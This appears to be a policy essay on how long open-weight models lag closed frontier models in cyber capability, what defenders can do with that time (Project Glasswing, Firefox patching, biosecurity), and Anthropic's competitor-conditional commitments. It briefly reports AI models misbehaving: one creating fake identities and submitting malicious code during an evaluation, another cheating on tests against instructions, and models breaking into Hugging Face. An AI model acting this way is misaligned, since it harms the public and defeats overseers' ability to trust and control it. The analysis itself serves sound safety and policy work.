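The Firefox attacks show how much a single repair can matter. According to LINUX.ORG.RU, each attack relied on a previously unpublished flaw that let the attacker escape from the browser's isolated process. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed it, so the same model then needed another way to escape.

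New physical defences against biological and similar weapons are often harder, more expensive and slower to produce than software patches, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). A few months of lag will therefore prevent a smaller share of the harm from biological attacks than from cyberattacks.

The lag can also serve as a warning. Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that societies dislike preparing for threats but respond strongly after the first small disaster, so governments would act long before criminals with open-weight models did catastrophic damage. He accepts that bioterrorism may be an exception, because attempts are so rare and AI improves so quickly that a very large attack might become possible before any small one happens. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months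 makes this exception more worrying.

The premise that restraint does not change the follower's date is roughly true for one company among several. Evidence on distillation suggests that pass-through is probably well under one half when rivals sell similar models. The premise does not depend on the length of the lag, and the argument relies on it less than one might expect, because defenders with early access can use the whole lag even if pass-through is zero. Pass-through only determines how much extra time the leader gains by waiting.

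A longer lag therefore weakens the claims that an equivalent model will soon follow and that it will do equal harm. It has little effect on the claims about attackers' readiness and the follower's date. The claim that misuse is the only risk is false at any lag, for reasons given after the calculation.

### Counting unprotected months

A simple calculation shows how the lag and the defenders' speed combine. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. The leader has the capability at month 0, and the other quantities are:

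- L, the lag from that day. It is longer than the published lag, which starts when the leader releases the model.
- P, the number of months for which the leader withholds the model from the public.
- d, the pass-through, from 0 to 1.
- S, the month in which defenders gain access to the capability.
- R, the number of months they then need to protect themselves.

The open-weight model arrives in month A = L + dP. Defenders gain access no later than that, because they can download the model too. Suppose that the leader's safeguards are perfect, so attackers cannot use the capability before month A. Defenders finish in month S + R, which gives

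unprotected months = max(0, S + R − A)

If the leader had released the model at once without safeguards, attackers and defenders would both have started in month 0, leaving R unprotected months. Restraint therefore removes A − S of those months, the length of the defenders' head start, up to a maximum of R. The table assumes that defenders need 12 months.

| What the leader does | L | P | d | S | A | Unprotected months |
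|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at once, no safeguards | any | 0 | – | 0 | – | 12 |
| Releases at once, perfect safeguards | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Releases at once, perfect safeguards | 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Releases at once, perfect safeguards | 12 | 0 | – | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Withholds for six months, defenders have access | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Withholds for three months, defenders shut out | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

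If defenders need twelve months and the lag is one month, the futility argument is nearly right, because perfect safeguards protect them for only one of those twelve months. With a lag of four months, the safeguards cover a third of the time defenders need, and with twelve months they cover all of it. The benefit therefore depends on the lag relative to the time defenders need. A four-month lag would protect them completely if they needed only three months, but would cover only a ninth of the time if they needed three years.

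The last two rows show that withholding a model can help or hurt defenders. Each month of withholding adds d months to their head start if they have access to the model during that time. If they have to wait along with everyone else, they lose a month of work and get back only d months from the follower's delay, so they are worse off unless pass-through is 1. In the last row, a three-month pause leaves defenders unprotected for 11 months, compared with 8 months under an immediate release with perfect safeguards.

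Project Glasswing resembles the row in which defenders have access, but only for its members. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, members had a head start of about 4.7 months. An outside organisation that first got such a model by downloading GLM-5.3 had no head start and would be unprotected for the full 12 months. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argues that the head start helps only if it extends beyond companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Outsiders do benefit when members fix software that everyone uses. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* accepts that letting the makers of major browsers and operating systems patch first is sensible, but contrasts their products with industrial control systems and medical device software, about which models have learned less.

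### What the calculation leaves out

Real safeguards don't stop every attacker. In the extreme case where they stop nobody, attackers gain the capability as soon as the leader releases the model, so an immediate release leaves 12 unprotected months. Three months of restricted release, with defenders working from the start, would reduce that to 9, even with no pass-through. Withholding a model is therefore most useful when its safeguards are weak, and it would gain nothing if the safeguards were perfect and pass-through were zero.

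Defenders also prepare gradually, whereas the calculation treats them as completely unprotected until the day they finish. Suppose instead that they repair their systems at a steady rate, and that each month's harm is proportional to the share they have not yet repaired. With a head start of h months, total harm falls to

(1 − h/R)²

of what an immediate release without safeguards would cause. With R at 12, a head start of one month then removes 16% of the harm instead of 8%, and four months remove 56% instead of 33%. The first months are worth the most because attackers miss the period when the most flaws are open. However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If one remaining flaw is enough to take over a system, repairing half of the flaws may protect it very little, and the simple count of months is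 closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes that the full danger begins the day the open-weight model arrives, which ignores attackers' costs and skills. Criminals need time to set up a new model and learn how to use it. Lambert notes that someone with the Firefox exploit still has to build a website around it and get people to visit. These delays give all defenders, including those without early access, some extra time after month A.

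Restraint also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues say they cannot use their method to weigh risks against benefits or to measure what society loses when a developer withholds a model. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe recalls similar fears about earlier tools that both attackers and defenders could use, such as the attack-testing software Metasploit, and thinks it was right each time to let defenders have them. Saxe would accept restrictions on a frontier model if the evidence supported them. Metasploit is an imperfect comparison because GLM-5.3 can carry out much more of an attack by itself.

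Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. They could also divert money and political attention from patching and better infrastructure, which would increase R, the time defenders need. If a restriction raised R from 12 months to 16, a four-month lag would leave defenders unprotected for 12 months, eliminating the restriction's whole benefit.

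### Risks that remain when the lag is short

A follower can undo the benefit of a leader's safeguards against misuse, because attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to abuse. Other risks do not move from one model to another in this way.

One risk is that a model acts harmfully while its developer or a tester is running it. During an evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). No criminal customer was involved, and the existence of an equally capable open-weight model would not have made the incident any less harmful. A developer that contains and monitors its own models therefore reduces this risk however long the lag is.

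Followers recreate the risk with their own models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some tests. But each developer's risk adds to the total, so one developer's precautions still reduce it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the chance falls to 7.8%, a reduction of almost a fifth.

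Sources disagree about how much open weights add to the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Z.ai and Concordia AI leave this risk out of their framework and find no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely than offering the same model as a closed service. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that precautions at a company like Anthropic do nothing about the powerful open-weight models that many other people will run with few controls. This is good reason to doubt that one company's precautions are enough, but the company still avoids accidents with its own models, which are usually the most capable.

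The value of protecting weights from theft depends on the lag. In one example, defenders need 12 months and have access from the start, but a thief publishes the model's weights in month 2. If the lag would otherwise have been twelve months, the theft raises the number of unprotected months from 0 to 10. If it would have been four months, the theft raises the number from 8 to 10. With a lag of one month, the theft makes no difference because an open-weight model is already available.

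Security still matters when the lag is short. A thief who keeps the stolen weights private has a frontier model that no open-weight model matches, and one who steals each new model never falls behind. The thief could also study the weights to find ways around the safeguards on the developer's own service. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may already be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers and that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A company therefore cannot wait to see whether its lead grows before it invests in security.

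Followers only partly recreate the danger of automated AI research. A downloadable model that is good at AI research would create this risk at perhaps a handful of companies and states, because few outsiders have the resources to train it further. Alexander thinks that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it, because they lack the computing power to train at the frontier. That is too strong, since some of them do have enough to train the weights further.

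For a leading developer considering a pause in this kind of research, the nearest closed rival may matter more than open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. If one company pauses, a rival with plenty of computing power could cross the same threshold soon afterwards. The pause still removes the risk inside the company that paused, but it may not delay the first dangerous acceleration by much.

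A leader that does not pause could lengthen the lag. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind and both sides improve at 14 ECI points a year. The leader's AI then doubles the leader's rate of progress to 28 points a year, while the followers continue at 14. After a year, the followers would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader had by then. Defenders would have much more time to prepare for misuse, but the leader would have gained that time by taking the risk that a pause is meant to avoid. If the leader instead paused training and pass-through were zero, its lead would be gone after four months.

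Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks a wide lead could make open-weight models matter less. In an exchange quoted in the essay on open models, he suggests, without confidence, that much stronger closed systems would find and stop terrorists who used an open-weight model a year or so behind. According to the essay, however, this would take worldwide surveillance, which does not exist and which no country could impose alone. The idea also depends on the leader being able to control the stronger systems, which a pause is partly meant to give it time to ensure.

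### When every developer points to another

The marginal risk of each release can be small while the total grows large. If everyone accepts new models that each add 10% to the existing risk, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases and 6.7 times as high after twenty. Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against earlier ones, which nobody can withdraw. The first *International AI Safety Report (2025)* compares this gradual increase to slowly heating water with a frog in it, and Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the second report.

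Developers already justify releases by comparing them with existing models. Meta's baseline for its Code World Model included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released after comparing it with earlier open-weight models. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but neither shows how much risk had built up since the first model in the series.

Open and closed developers can also cite each other's releases to justify their own, so the danger to the public could rise even while both follow their own rules. The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI recommends lighter checks for open-weight models that are well below the closed frontier, so each advance by a closed developer makes the next open release look less advanced by comparison. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard was about marginal risk, so each open release made it easier to meet.

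Raman and colleagues suggest also comparing models with what people can do without AI, a baseline that does not rise with each release. They want thresholds to include a margin of safety, and for open-weight models they suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert. In their framework, Z.ai and Concordia AI ask developers to check periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. Neither approach covers what a closed developer should do once other companies have passed the limit. Refusing to release a model at that point may protect nobody while depriving people of its benefits.

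Marginal risk, which the futility argument relies on, is the right measure of what one company's decision changes, but it assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Suppose two companies can each release an equally dangerous model. If each expects the other to go ahead, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, and both release. If both had held back, the public would have avoided the harm. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. If one developer's restraint leads others to hold back too, it is therefore worth more than the count of unprotected months suggests.

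## What defenders can do with the time

How much a lag protects people depends on how long defenders need. In 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and can send updates straight to its users, fixed hundreds of flaws in a single month with help from Claude Mythos Preview. By November, open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. New defences against biological weapons take longer than either.

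### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between a dangerous capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

The argument starts from two cost trends. Training the best model becomes more expensive every year, but matching performance that someone has already reached quickly becomes cheaper. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the wait at a year or less. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from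 hacking the power grid, it has to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach while more people can afford it each year.

For this reason Toner rejects nonproliferation as a lasting answer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner compares this with the control of nuclear weapons, which works partly because a bomb still needs a lot of enriched uranium. If that amount kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective. Toner also disagrees with supporters of open models who stop at this objection, because the attacks would still be possible and somebody would have to prepare for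 them.

Toner supports delay for a limited time. Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting a capability. A scaling commitment can help with both, because it requires a company to test for dangerous abilities and to hold back a model that has them but lacks adequate safeguards.

Two earlier papers contain much of this argument. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that cheaper computing lets more people reach a given capability but also lets the biggest spenders go further, so large developers will tend to discover new capabilities first and can warn others. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows.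 It recommends measures that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came close to that. Toner also limits the argument to misuse and is less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

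A buffer reduces harm only if several things happen before an open-weight model catches up:

- Someone notices the capability.
- The people who can do something about it hear of it or get access to the model.
- They develop a fix.
- The owners of the systems at risk install it.

Losses at each step compound. If the warning reaches the makers of 70% of vulnerable systems, the makers fix 70% of those, and 70% of owners install the fix in time, only 34% of the systems are safe.

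### Project Glasswing

Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before releasing it, so the buffer began no later than the announcement on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* describes as a public sibling of Mythos.

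The American government interrupted this access in mid-June by banning the use of Mythos worldwide, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) adds that the White House had reportedly held up a wider rollout to companies, partly because computing power was short. The ban gave defenders who lost access less time to work, but did not stop Chinese developers from training their own models.

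Within a month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists one that had been in the browser for 20 years.

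Mozilla was also able to fix the bugs it found. It repaired 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded that the technology favours defenders as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

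Open-source software is a harder case. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals of the results. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the 22 May counts in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November counts. The May number of possible flaws comes from Anthropic's progress report, also dated 22 May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
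|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers (the people who look after each project) fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 640 a month. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. At 100 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports outstanding in November, even if nobody found another flaw.

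That figure overstates how much work is needed. Some of the reports are wrong, many concern minor flaws, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. But the patch rate is not much higher for serious flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it believed to be high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%).

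Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well within any recent estimate of the lag. That average leaves out the slow cases that are still unpatched, so the true average is longer, perhaps by a lot. Several maintainers told the company they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up.

Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each finding and judge its severity, because maintainers already receive a flood of worthless reports written by AI. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed that 94% of the reviewed findings were real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check. In October it began offering open-source projects a scanning service that leaves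 more of the checking to maintainers. The security company VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Critics of the programme have mostly focused on these low numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public list of individual flaws marks only 217 as fixed, while its summary page gives 629. Both counts are small compared with the number of findings.

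VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, since maintainers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix for it. The rise in findings that duplicated someone else's, from two in September to 1,670 in November, is more worrying. VulnCheck explains that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw. An attacker with a similar model could also discover it.

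An open-weight model of similar strength arrived 143 days after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI had released a comparable closed model, GPT-5.5, within weeks. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models in tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 28 August, was a much closer match. Donweb's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, includes one comparison in which the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

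Garrity looked at Anthropic's figures about eleven days after that release. The summary page then listed 421 patched flaws, and by Garrity's calculation fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Project Glasswing had by then made some very widely used products safer, especially Firefox. But most of the known flaws in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned were still unpatched when attackers could first download a model able to find many of them.

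Code ownership seems to explain much of this difference. Anthropic's customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). A volunteer who has no time to read the reports might benefit from paid help with checking and repairs, but would not benefit from a stronger model with a longer head start.

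### Getting fixes installed

A patch protects people only once they install it. Until then, it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks already use known flaws that companies have not patched. Those companies have reasons to wait, because an untested patch can crash a system and installing one often means taking the system offline.

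AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to turn a patch into an attack. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos produced its first demonstration of an attack on a Windows flaw in 31 minutes and built each of its eight full Windows attacks in under six hours. Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also do this with their safeguards switched off, though less often. Digital Today reports that real attackers exploited flaws in two programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, 20 hours and just under 10 hours, respectively, after the flaws became public.

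Open-weight models have since gained this ability. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working attacks. The model succeeded against every version released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Each version cost roughly $1,000 to attack, but the whole project, including preparation and experiments, cost more than $100,000, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

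Mozilla had used its early access about as well as any organisation, and Firefox installs its own updates, which is close to the best case for defenders. Its users were still exposed, because each new fix reveals a flaw days before the update reaches them. A head start lets defenders fix old flaws but doesn't close this recurring gap, which they can shorten only by changing how they work. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which the researchers think may still be too slow.

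Here is how the time for each step compares with the lag in cyber capability. The comparison is rough because the times come from different sources and cover different software.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos turns a Windows patch into an attack | under 6 hours |
| GLM-5.3 turns a Firefox fix into an attack | 12 to 48 hours |
| Firefox or Chrome ships its next update | up to 1 week |
| Maintainers patch a serious open-source flaw, if they have patched it at all | 2 weeks on average |
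| Finders normally keep an unpatched flaw secret | 90 days |
| An open-weight model matches the closed frontier in cyber, by AISI's estimate | 4 to 7 months |
| Maintainers clear the reports outstanding in November, at the 2026 pace | almost 4 years |

Even the shortest of these lags is long enough to fix one flaw in well-run software, but the 90-day disclosure convention already uses up much of it. A flaw found after 30 May could still have been within its 90 days when GLM-5.3's weights came out. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. That would put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind, though keeping a flaw secret for long is less useful when other people's models can find it too.

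Faster patching also carries a risk, because an organisation that skips testing to beat attackers may bring down its own systems. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

### Defences against biological weapons

Software defenders can copy a fix to a million machines in a day, but most defences against a pathogen are physical, and someone has to make and deliver them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders may have needed only a few weeks for Mythos, whereas vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment have long lead times. They doubt that the United States could build up its defences after developers have trained the models that make an attack easier.

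The development of Covid-19 vaccines was very fast, helped by enormous public funding and years of earlier research on similar viruses. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use eleven months later. Manufacturers then needed many more months to produce enough for everyone. Even the eleven months before authorisation were longer than AISI's estimate of the cyber lag.

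Screening DNA orders needs less new science but has also taken years. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. President Biden's executive order on AI called for American screening rules in October 2023. The White House published a framework in April 2024, with requirements due to start a year later. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Air filtration is also slow, because owners have to improve ventilation one building at a time.

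Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's February 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do so. By June 2026, people could download models about as generally capable as those that had led several companies to add biological safeguards in 2025. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, which nobody has measured well, the buffer lasted about 16 months. That would have been long enough to stockpile masks and perhaps to put screening rules into force, but much too short to refit a country's buildings.

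A pause of a few months by one developer cannot make up such a difference. Defenders gain more here by starting earlier, when tests first suggest that a capability is coming. That also makes access to the dangerous model less important than it is in cyber. Mozilla needed Mythos to find its flaws, but a health ministry can buy masks or improve ventilation without using the model, and both protect against many airborne diseases. The ministry instead needs developers to give it a clear, early and credible warning.

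### Who gets to use the time

Restricted release gives the most help to organisations that were already well defended. Ee and Kraprayoon, who in 2025 recommended a programme much like Glasswing, note that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, water companies and port authorities tend to have old systems, small security teams and little money to compete with banks for staff. Many have managed with weak defences because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attacks could change that quickly.

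Opening the model to everyone would not solve this problem, since a hospital still needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into systems that must not stop. Ee and Kraprayoon propose three kinds of work:

- Governments would decide whom to help first. They could start with energy, water, transport and communications, or with security and cloud companies whose tools protect many customers at once.
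- Developers, security firms and national laboratories would turn general models into tools that a hospital or utility can actually run. An American health research agency, ARPA-H, is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.
- Engineers would go to the organisations that cannot install such tools alone.

This would cost money and take longer than a single lag, but the tools and trained staff would still be useful for the next model. Anthropic widened access to its bug-hunting AI in October, replacing Project Glasswing and a separate programme for security professionals with three access tiers. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still see repairs as the bottleneck.

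A buffer can also go unused. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Too few vulnerable old people were vaccinated in that time, and the available vaccines were weaker than the best foreign ones, so many people died when the policy ended. Even when unused, a buffer keeps a useful model from the public and makes the developer's claims about that model hard for outsiders to check. The open-source figures from Project Glasswing partly support the worry that a buffer will go unused, although the maintainers were working and had more reports than they could handle.

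Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems in 2026. Open-weight models suit such work because investigators can run them on their own machines, keep sensitive records in-house and avoid the refusals that closed models often give to questions about attacks. Price is another advantage. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep reports that GLM-5.3 was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 at finding flaws in its test, and cost $0.15 for each real flaw found, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8. Fasano and colleagues criticise Z.ai for GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but agree that the model can help people secure their systems.

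Smaller organisations probably gain the most from these benefits, but an open release gives attackers the same model on the same day. Attackers can use a newly found flaw within hours, while defenders have to confirm it, write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it. Making flaws easier to find also does little for a project whose maintainers already have more reports than they can read. It therefore makes sense to give defenders early access even if the weights will soon be public. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 during the two weeks before its release. In Anthropic's figures, a serious open-source patch takes about two weeks on average, but those figures leave out all the slow ones.

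## What the written commitments say about a lead

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, unless a rival was about to build one with weaker safeguards. It now promises to delay only when it has a clear lead or when its rivals are careful too. OpenAI has kept thresholds that apply whether or not it is ahead. In August 2026, it delayed part of its work on a model called Astra after concluding that the model might have crossed one of these thresholds.

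### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened this exception to include cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the American government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, the wider exception made all of Anthropic's promises conditional in principle.

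Version 3.0 divides the policy into three parts:

- Company plans are the safeguards Anthropic expects to have whatever other companies do.
- Industry-wide recommendations are the steps it thinks all leading developers would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.
- Commitments related to competitors apply if Anthropic is ahead, or if its rivals have strong safeguards.

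For the most advanced models, Anthropic's plans are much weaker than its recommendations. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, a developer make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage is to research stronger security, keep records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. Protecting model weights against theft by states was a commitment in the old policy and is now a recommendation.

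Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had weak ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how close its rivals are. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a rival about to cross the threshold. The new one lets it continue unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close.

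With an open-closed lag of four months, the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy permit much the same thing. An open developer without lasting safeguards would arguably be about to pass the threshold, so Anthropic could have used the old version's exception. The versions differ more as the lag grows. If every rival were two years behind, the old version would have required a pause at any threshold where safeguards were missing, while the new version requires a pause at only one threshold.

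### When Anthropic is in the lead

The commitments related to competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the appendix covers three situations. In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

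A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic measures this doubling against the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they bring an 81-fold gain in a year at double speed.

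In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep the overall pace of progress steady, even if progress would be far slower without them.

The promise to delay therefore does not cover a model that is dangerous only because of its skill at cyberattacks or weapons design, and it did not apply to Mythos Preview. In the appendix, the company also states an intention to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

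How long would the promised delay last? Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant". Suppose it stops delaying once its lead over the nearest competitor has shrunk to m months. A starting lead of T months shrinks by 1 − p months for each month of delay, where p is pass-through, so the longest delay is

D = (T − m) / (1 − p)

The table gives this delay in months for two possible meanings of "significant".

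| Lead at the start | Stops at 3 months, p = 0 | Stops at 3 months, p = 0.5 | Stops at 6 months, p = 0 | Stops at 6 months, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| 12 months | 9 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 months | 21 | 42 | 18 | 36 |

With a four-month lead, the promise probably never takes effect, because a competitor that close will "soon" have such a model. At best, it produces a delay of a month or two. With a 12-month lead, the delay could be substantial, and with a 24-month lead, it could last years.

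The delay can end once the lead is gone, even if the safety work is unfinished. That work could take a long time. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that the strongest level of protection for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. With a 12-month lead, the company might delay for nine months, use up its lead and then proceed without the argument it had been waiting for. A 24-month lead gives it a much better chance of finishing the safety work.

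The published open-closed lag also overstates the lead that matters here, because the nearest competitor is usually another closed developer, as OpenAI was when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic cannot easily observe what these rivals are developing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best available model at the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

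Starting a delay also requires stronger evidence than ending one. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only if it has "clear evidence" of a lead, but it can end the delay as soon as it no longer believes it has one.

### Whether open developers count as competitors

Anthropic's appendix does not define "competitor" or mention open weights. The first promise depends on who will develop a highly capable model, so on a plain reading an open developer counts if it is close enough to developing one. Counting open developers makes no difference as long as a closed rival is closer.

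It makes a large difference in the second situation, where Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed these competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay until it can. This is the part of the policy that could allow several careful companies to slow down together.

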